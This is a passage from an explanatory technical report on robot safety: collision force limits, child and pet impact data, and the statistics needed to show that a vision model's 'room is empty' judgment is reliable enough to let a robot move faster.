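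The same formulas give the peak force and energy at the two speeds:

| Contact with the UR10e | Limit for brief contact | At 0.25 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 52 N, 0.018 J | 310 N, 0.64 J |
| Hand against a table | 280 N | 226 N, 0.34 J | 1,354 N, 12.2 J |
| Back, free to move | 420 N | 137 N, 0.27 J | 820 N, 9.6 J |

The energy rises 36-fold and the force sixfold in every row. All three contacts stay within the limits at the lower speed. At the higher speed, the free hand exceeds its limit by only about a tenth because the arm knocks it aside, but the trapped hand takes almost five times the permitted force.

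The model used to predict contact force is least reliable for trapped hands. Kirschner and colleagues drove four robots into a force gauge at speeds that should have produced 280 newtons, and one produced 427. They also found that the specification's definitions conflict when a contact is short but the hand can't recoil. Depending on the interpretation, the UR10e's speed limit is either 1.25 or 0.28 metres a second. They recommend measuring the force instead, although checking three contact points for two body parts takes more than five hours.

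### Which protections still help at the higher speed

Collision detection stops an arm when it meets unexpected resistance, but at high speed this comes too late to soften the first blow. In the model, the time from first touch to peak force is

time = (π / 2) × √(μ / k)

For the hand against the table, that is 19 milliseconds. The brakes in the earlier worked example would slow the robot by less than 0.1 metres a second in that time, even if they engaged on first contact. Collision detection can still end the squeeze that follows, which matters most to someone who is trapped.

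Padding reduces the force from the first moment of contact, but it has to be thick. At 0.25 metres a second, the trapped hand is soft enough by itself to keep the force below 280 newtons. To stay below the same limit at 1.5 metres a second, the hand and a springy pad would together have to compress by almost 9 centimetres. A thin foam sleeve would reduce the force but not make the collision harmless.

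Touch-sensitive covers and bumpers are useful here because they don't depend on the judgment that failed. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024) describes one such cover, Airskin, rated at performance level e. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of a Pepper robot intended for a public library. The robot detected most obstacles, but its camera was not safety-rated, so its safety-rated bumper was critical. Its target speed was 0.3 metres a second when it drove itself, but under remote control it went faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force.

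### Where the limits come from

The limits mark the onset of pain, not injury. The specification's pressure limits for clamping come from a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed a small block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact came from a survey of older literature. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call these force limits preliminary and propose replacements in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*.

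They tested 112 people of working age, using a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. They increased the load until the person reported slight pain. Some of the limits they propose for blunt contact are:

| Body part | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Forehead | 110 N | 150 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

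The impact limit averaged 1.8 times the clamping limit across the body, close to the specification's factor of two, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

Behrens and colleagues set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as the specification does for clamping pressure, so about three in four people would feel pain at the limit. Behrens and colleagues also cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at roughly three times the pain limit, which leaves some margin before injury. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han and colleagues (2022) found minor bruises in very few subjects, even at the most pain they could bear.

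The speed limit for hitting a person's head is much lower than for the rest of the body. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Panda, a light arm, and averaged them over many positions. The limit was 1.5 metres a second for an adult's chest, but only 0.28 for the forehead and 0.22 for the face. Even the standard's "reduced speed" of 0.25 metres a second is slightly too fast for the face.

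Nobody in these tests was a young child, asleep or ill. The physicians advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could have unpredictable consequences. The body masses also have a narrow basis, since the ISO specification's bibliography lists a 1988 report on male military aviators as a source for them. ISO (2014) warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from collisions with household robots.

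Changing only the mass in the formula to a child's would make the speed limit less safe. If a child's hand were counted as 0.2 kilograms, the UR10e's permitted speed would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 metres a second, because a lighter hand recoils more easily. The calculation also needs the child's force limit and tissue stiffness, but pain tests on children to obtain them would be hard to justify.

### A child's head at the height of an adult's hip

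A small child's head is at about the height of an adult's hip. A designer who expects an arm to meet adults at that height might accept 1.5 metres a second, because the Panda's limit for the pelvis is 1.8. If the arm hits a three-year-old's face instead, it is moving at almost seven times the limit for an adult's face.

The best evidence on children comes from crash tests. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into a 15-kilogram dummy representing a child of three to five. The robot weighed 60 kilograms alone and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger. They scored head impacts using the head injury criterion, which is calculated from the head's acceleration. The car industry accepts scores up to 500, the level at which the risk of serious injury is 5%.

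| Impact speed | Head injury score | Risk of serious chest injury |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | Not significant |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | Not significant |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 (14% risk) | 32% at 60 kg, 51% at 133 kg |

The highest speed is realistic in a home, where a child running at 1.5 metres a second could meet a robot driving towards them at 1.6. The percentages are less certain than they look, because researchers haven't agreed on injury probabilities for children. Paez-Granados and Billard instead scaled the child's readings to adult equivalents using known differences in bones and tissue.

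The low scores at 1.5 metres a second are reassuring about the blow, but not about the fall afterwards. In 7 of the 14 tests with the child dummy, hitting the concrete floor would have caused a serious head injury, and the robot's speed made little difference. Real children might be hurt less, because a dummy can't put out its hands to break its fall. The simulations also predicted more harm than the crash tests, with the risk of a skull fracture reaching 5% at 1.41 metres a second.

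In the simulations, making a robot lighter helps protect a child's head only if the robot weighs well under 20 kilograms. Above that, extra weight barely changes the combined mass of robot and head used in the contact model. With the dummy's 2.7-kilogram head, the combined mass is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot and 2.6 for a 133-kilogram one. A rubber surface helped far more, lowering the simulated head injury score by up to 93%.

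Other researchers have tried to fill the gap without testing children. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) cites a 2013 study that estimated children's injuries from car-accident data. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes tests in which a 200-kilogram robot hit a child dummy at about 0.6 and 1.7 metres per second. The dummy was fixed to a wall, so the tests were closer to a robot trapping a child in a corner.

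### A pet under a foot or wheel

A wheel or foot injures a small animal mainly through the robot's weight. A 60-kilogram robot on four wheels puts about 150 newtons on each wheel, and a walking robot of the same weight puts almost 600 on the ground when it stands on one foot. A 4-kilogram cat weighs about 40 newtons. Moving slowly gives the animal more time to get away and the robot more time to stop, but it doesn't reduce the load.

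The protections that help people are weaker when a robot comes down on an animal's paw. A walking robot's foot meets resistance at every step, so its sensors may register a paw as uneven floor. Padding spreads the robot's weight but doesn't reduce it. A wheeled robot can have a low skirt that stops the motors when it touches something, which protects the paw if the robot stops before the wheel reaches it, but a similar device is difficult to build for a leg.

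Contact limits for pets would need separate research. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* cites a 2023 study that used rabbits, but that study's aim was to develop safety criteria for human fingers.

### A sleeper against a bed or floor

A person asleep on the floor behaves almost like the infinite mass in Zanella and colleagues' version of the model, because the floor stops the body from moving away. A mattress gives way only partly. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.10 metres a second for the Panda when a face might be trapped, using the specification's estimate of the robot's mass. At 1.5 metres a second, the arm has more than 200 times as much kinetic energy as it does at that limit.

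The higher limit for brief contact doesn't suit a sleeper either. ISO (2016) defines such contact by the person's ability to recoil or retract from the robot. A sleeping person doesn't pull away until they wake, and a baby may be unable to even then. The subjects Behrens and colleagues tested were awake, though they wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. In the clamping tests, each subject also held a switch that released the press immediately.

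The robot's response after a collision therefore matters more for a sleeper than for a worker who can step back. An arm that stops and locks its brakes keeps pressing on the person, while one that goes limp may rest its weight on them. It is usually safer for the arm to back away along the path it came from. The contents list in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) includes a clause on moving a robot without drive power. This would let a colleague free a trapped worker, but in a bedroom at night there may be nobody to move the arm.

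### Carried objects

The force limits assume a blunt contact, but a robot often hits a person with whatever it is holding. A force of 100 newtons through a round pad 3 centimetres wide produces a pressure of about 14 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). The same force through a tip of one square millimetre produces 10,000 N/cm². Behrens and colleagues' clamping limits for a small, flat block range from 40 to 170 N/cm². A robot holding scissors is not safe to touch at any useful speed.

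The robot's effective mass includes the full mass of its load, so ten kilograms in the UR10e's gripper would lower the robot's speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.31 to 0.22 metres a second. If the gripper drops that load from 1.2 metres, the load lands with about 118 joules, almost ten times the energy of the arm hitting a trapped hand at 1.5 metres a second. If the robot is carrying hot liquid, an emergency stop can spill it over the person the stop is meant to protect.

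ISO/TS 15066 requires integrators to consider sharp edges, dropped workpieces and hot materials in their risk assessment. According to ISO (2025), the newer standard does not cover hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. A sensible design would cap the robot's speed for each kind of load, even when the model reports an empty room.

### A walking robot that falls

Slowing a walking robot does little to soften its fall. If a 60-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules. Walking at 1.5 metres a second adds only about 68 joules. Walking slowly may make a fall less likely, but someone on the floor beneath the robot would still bear much of its weight.

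The person or animal that the robot missed can also make the robot fall. A toddler might grab its leg, or a dog might run between its feet. Cutting the power after the collision would then make things worse.

### Accidents with unexpected people

Two well-known accidents involved people in a robot's path, though neither was clearly caused by a wrong judgment that no one was present. In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 136 kilograms collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in California, causing minor injuries. His parents said the robot knocked him down and drove over his foot. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he ran into it, which would mean its sensors had detected him.

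In November 2023, an industrial robot in South Korea killed a man who was inspecting its sensor at a vegetable-sorting plant. The arm pushed him against a conveyor belt. Press reports said the robot had failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. The sensor was for locating boxes, not detecting people, so better judgment of whether anyone was present was not the obvious fix. The man was within reach of an arm that could still move, and no separate safeguard stopped it.

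## How reliable an absence judgment would have to be

How often a robot hits someone it has missed depends on four things: how often it asks to move fast, how often someone is there when it asks, how often the model misses that person, and how often the robot then touches them. Multiplying the four gives the average number of contacts:

contacts per hour = requests per hour × chance of presence × chance of a miss × chance of contact

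Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten requests an hour to move faster, someone is in the space for 1% of those requests, and the model misses 1% of the people it should detect. The robot would then make 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 fast motions per hour near an undetected person, or one every 1,000 hours, which is about six weeks of continuous work. If one in 100 of those motions touches the person, contact happens about once in 11 years. The owner of a single robot might accept that rate, but a company with 1,000 of them would have a contact about every four days.

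The chance of contact is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody records the times when the model misses a person and the robot doesn't hit them. It also depends on how long each permission lasts. If one judgment allows ten minutes of fast movement instead of ten seconds, the system makes fewer requests, but the robot has more time to hit someone.

Performance level d, the grade to plan for in an industrial cell, allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The example's rate of 10⁻³, which doesn't account for the chance of contact, is 1,000 times that limit. This comparison shows the scale of the problem, but reaching 10⁻⁶ would not be enough for a model to comply with the standard, because the level covers equipment failures, not misses by a model that is working normally. Designers also consider people's exposure when choosing the level, so multiplying by the chance that someone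 is present partly counts exposure twice.

Still, 10⁻⁶ is a fair target for something that replaces a scanner. To reach it without relying on luck to prevent contact, the miss rate would have to be 10⁻⁶ / (10 × 0.01), or 1 in 100,000. The best detectors in the tests on street pictures missed about 1 adult in 20.

### How many trials it takes to show this

If a model has a miss rate *p*, the chance that it detects everyone in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use this to calculate how many trials without a failure a test needs:

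n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence and a small *p*, this is almost exactly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* patients without one, the complication rate could plausibly still be as high as 3/*n*.

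Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 independent trials, each with a person present, and no misses. At one trial a minute, eight hours a day, that is 625 working days. AEGIS's model detected the hand in all ten test pictures that contained one, but with only ten trials the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

One miss raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials, and two raise it to about 630,000. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that nobody can find and repair the line of code where a neural network went wrong. The developer can retrain the network, but that produces a new model whose miss rate needs a new test.

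A less demanding target allows some misses during testing. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss at most 1 in 500 signs. If it is tested on 100,000 pictures of stop signs, it meets that target with 99.99% confidence if it misses fewer than 149.

A designer can also lower the detection threshold until the model misses nobody in the test, and then count the false alarms. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues tried this for shop tills that estimate whether a customer is under 18. In a simulation with 60 minors, a threshold that caught all of them also flagged 18% of adults. With 600 minors, it flagged 29%, mainly because the program estimated that one of them was almost 27. A robot's threshold could depend on one person curled up under a grey blanket, and the robot would then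 also slow down for many empty blankets. Choosing the threshold after the test also makes the result look better than it is, so a designer should set the threshold beforehand and count the misses on new people.

### Why accuracy in mostly empty rooms says little

In the warehouse example, a program that always answers "empty" is right 99% of the time. A model with 99.8% accuracy could be right about 99.9% of empty rooms but still judge one in ten occupied rooms to be empty. On a test set in which half the rooms were occupied, the same model would score 95%.

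Wiesbrock shows the same effect with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must reflect how often each case occurs in use. The miss rate doesn't depend on how many empty rooms are in the test set, but it does depend on the mix of people. Suppose a model misses 0.1% of people standing in plain view and 9.1% of people lying down or covered. If 10% of the people are lying down or covered and the rest are standing in plain view, the model misses 1% overall. In a home where half the people are lying down or covered, the same model misses 4.6%.

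Collecting the trials during normal work would take far too long. At ten requests an hour, with someone present for 1% of them, a single robot would need more than 340 years to encounter 300,000 people, so testers have to place people in the room deliberately.

The chance of presence also determines how far an "empty" answer can be trusted. For a model with a 1% miss rate and no false alarms, the figures are:

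| Someone is there at | "Empty" answers that are wrong | Fast motions near an undetected person per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests | 1 in 9,900 | 1 |
| 10% of requests | 1 in 900 | 10 |
| 50% of requests | 1 in 100 | 50 |

If a company tests a model in a quiet storeroom and then installs it in a busy aisle, the robot could make 50 times as many dangerous motions, even though the model's miss rate hasn't changed.

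### Why a thousand pictures of one sleeper are not a thousand trials

Consecutive pictures of the same scene are nearly identical, so each new one adds little evidence. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a learned car detector that uses laser scans stayed within an error limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. When they treated every frame as independent, the data gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons. When they treated each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 of those answers remained definite.

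One of Patel and Jung's two datasets had 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, each about 20 seconds long. Confirming a 1% error limit would have taken at least 368 error-free recordings, on top of 299 for choosing the detector's threshold. They studied false detections rather than misses, but they note that missed objects need a separate target and that the same minimum applies. They also require enough recordings for each condition, so a warehouse that is sunlit by day and dim at night would need 300,000 trials in each kind of light to support the same claim for both.

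A year without a miss is strong evidence of a low miss rate only if misses are independent. A robot that makes ten requests an hour makes 80 in an eight-hour night. If the model misses a sleeping person at the first request, it will probably miss them at the other 79. If all misses came in such nights, the robot would still average one dangerous motion per 1,000 hours, but it would make 80 of them in one night about every nine years and have a 90% chance of getting through a given year without any. If misses were independent at the same average rate, which is almost nine a year, that chance would be about 1 in 6,000.

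Clustering is also worse for the sleeper, because if each fast motion has a 1% chance of touching them, 80 motions together have a 55% chance of touching them at least once.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what an assessor can conclude from a test without failures when failures may cluster. Failures can cluster because the inputs that cause them often resemble each other, and the surroundings can keep producing such inputs for some time. A first failure may also corrupt the program's memory and cause the next one. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor has too little confidence in a system beforehand, a long run without failures can eventually lower that confidence, because a system that rarely starts failing but then keeps failing would also be expected to produce such a run. The assessor therefore needs other reasons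 to trust the model before the test begins, such as knowing which people and postures were in its training data.

Asking the model about several pictures has the same weakness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives how reliably a model must detect a sign in each frame, assuming that the frames are independent. Under that assumption, a model that misses 1% of people would miss the same person in three pictures one time in a million. But suppose the model always misses 0.2% of people because of where they are, and misses another 0.8% at random. Using three pictures then reduces the miss rate from 1% to 0.2%, and using more pictures doesn't reduce it further.

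Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe a mobile robot that uses a vision-language model to work out where it shouldn't go. They assume that a danger the model overlooks at one moment is hard to detect at the next, and they set aside a third of the permitted risk for situations in which the model can't detect the danger at all. This is more realistic than treating each picture as independent evidence. Their method guarantees that 90% of journeys are safe, provided that the model's detection rate, which they estimated from a test on 100 pictures, holds in use. That is useful for research, but far from meeting a limit of one dangerous event in a million hours.

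### Adding a second sensor

If either of two sensors can slow the robot, it speeds up near a person only when both miss them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two detectors with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is 0 if the misses are independent and grows as the detectors miss more of the same people. If one detector misses 10% of people and the other misses 5%, they both miss the same 0.5% of people if their misses are independent, but the same 5% if the first detector also misses everyone the second one misses.

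In the warehouse example, a second sensor that also misses 1% of people would have these effects:

| Correlation between the misses | Both sensors miss | One fast motion near an undetected person every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 people | 100,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 0.25 | 1 in 390 | 3,900 hours |
| 0.6 | 1 in 170 | 1,700 hours |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 hours |

Even with two fully independent sensors, the rate would be ten times the target of 10⁻⁶ an hour. To meet the target, each sensor would have to miss no more than 1 person in 316.

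Testing would take far fewer trials, though, if the sensors' misses were independent. By the method in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), each sensor would need about 1,200 trials without a miss instead of 300,000. But this requires showing that the misses are almost independent, with a correlation below about 0.003 in this case. Confirming that takes roughly 270,000 trials with both sensors. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving a low enough correlation takes as much data as testing the whole system directly.

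Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between neural networks that recognise letters or small photographs. Two networks with different designs and separate training data still had a correlation of 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. The correlation fell to about 0.25 when each network received an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. These were simple tasks, and the researchers caution that the results don't apply directly to sensors that differ physically, such as a camera and a radar. But the results suggest that adding a camera on the opposite wall helps more than adding another model that uses the same camera.

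Vision-language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, asked 17 of them questions about pictures and found an average correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between families. On one set of questions, all 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters. For 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it, which is a good reason to let any single report of a person slow the robot instead of taking a majority vote. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a few pictures for which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. By contrast, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models of different designs on college-level questions. But models may well differ more in what they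 know about electronics than in whether they can detect a half-hidden person. None of these tests measured missed people, so a designer can't use their correlations in the formula.

A physically different sensor is more promising. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption is wrong when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when the sensors' recorded positions are wrong although each sensor still appears to work. In a warehouse, a metal cabinet can also hide a person from both the camera and the radar. If that happens to 1 person in 1,000, the two sensors together will miss at least 1 in 1,000, however well each works otherwise. The choice of a second sensor therefore depends mostly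 on who could be hidden from both. A pressure mat costs more than a second camera, but it detects a person behind the cabinet.

### Limiting the extra speed

A lower top speed reduces the harm when the model misses a person, though it doesn't make misses less frequent. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 metres a second shortens a one-metre reach from four seconds to two, ignoring acceleration. This saves 60% as much time as raising it to 1.5 metres a second would, with a ninth of the impact energy.

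For the UR10e arm discussed earlier, a speed of 0.5 metres a second would keep a blow to an adult's free hand or back within the contact limits. It would still be too fast for a hand trapped against a table, and probably for a face. If the designer can prevent the arm from hitting heads or trapping hands, or choose a speed that is safe in those cases too, the contact limits protect a person even when the model misses them. The model then only decides when the robot works a little faster, so it no longer needs a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. This option gives up part of the productivity gain but needs far less evidence than the others.

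### Using the judgment only where entry is controlled

Locked doors, access cards and a check before work starts reduce the chance that someone is there. If they cut that chance from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the model can miss 1 person in 1,000 and still meet the target. Testing the model would then take 3,000 trials instead of 300,000, which a determined manufacturer could carry out.

The company would then have to show that people are present that rarely, which by the rule of three takes 30,000 independent checks in which someone looks and finds nobody. Multiplying the upper limits from the two tests gives a cautious estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that estimates multiplied in this way are more pessimistic than the stated 95% confidence level implies, so comparing them with a limit from a single test can be misleading. For example, a designer might choose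 a better camera over a locked room only because the calculation for the locked room includes more safety margins.

A more serious problem is that the people who remain in a controlled room are not typical. An access gate stops the worker who would have walked in upright and in plain view. Anyone still inside may be a technician lying under a conveyor or someone who fell asleep behind the shelves, and the model is more likely to miss them. The 3,000 trials must therefore consist of such cases, or the calculation overstates the improvement. Controlling access is mostly not an option in homes, except perhaps for a garage or a utility room.

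### Comparing the model with a human check

Factories trust a worker to look into a cell and press a reset button, and workers surely miss people more often than 1 time in 100,000, so demanding that rate from a model may seem unfair. An employer could instead measure how often workers miss volunteers hidden in the cell, and require the model to do at least as well on the same cases. If workers missed 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 trials without a miss would support the claim that the model does at least as well.

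This comparison is much easier to make than the equivalent one for cars. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly proving a car's perception is safer than a human's, measured by fatal accidents, would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled pictures and cost more than a trillion euros. Robot testers can count how often the model misses a person instead of counting deaths, and they can run as many tests as they need.

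A model with the same miss rate as a worker would be less safe if it checked the cell more often. A worker might check the cell twice in an eight-hour shift, while a model that receives ten requests an hour checks it 80 times. If someone is equally likely to be present at each check, the model would wrongly clear an occupied cell 40 times as often. If the worker misses 1 person in 1,000, the model could miss only 1 in 40,000 to match the worker over a whole shift.

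Having a person walk around the room to confirm each "empty" judgment would in principle add a second detector, whose misses should have little to do with the camera's. But the check loses time overall if the walk takes 20 seconds and the robot then saves three seconds on a single reach. It makes sense only before a long stretch of fast work in a room that people can't enter unnoticed.

Watching the camera picture from a control room is quicker, but the supervisor can't see a person who is hidden from the camera. It is also nearly impossible for the supervisor to stay attentive. In the warehouse example, only about 1 in 9,900 of the pictures that the model classifies as empty contains a person, so a supervisor who checks ten an hour would get a picture with a person in it about once every 1,000 hours.
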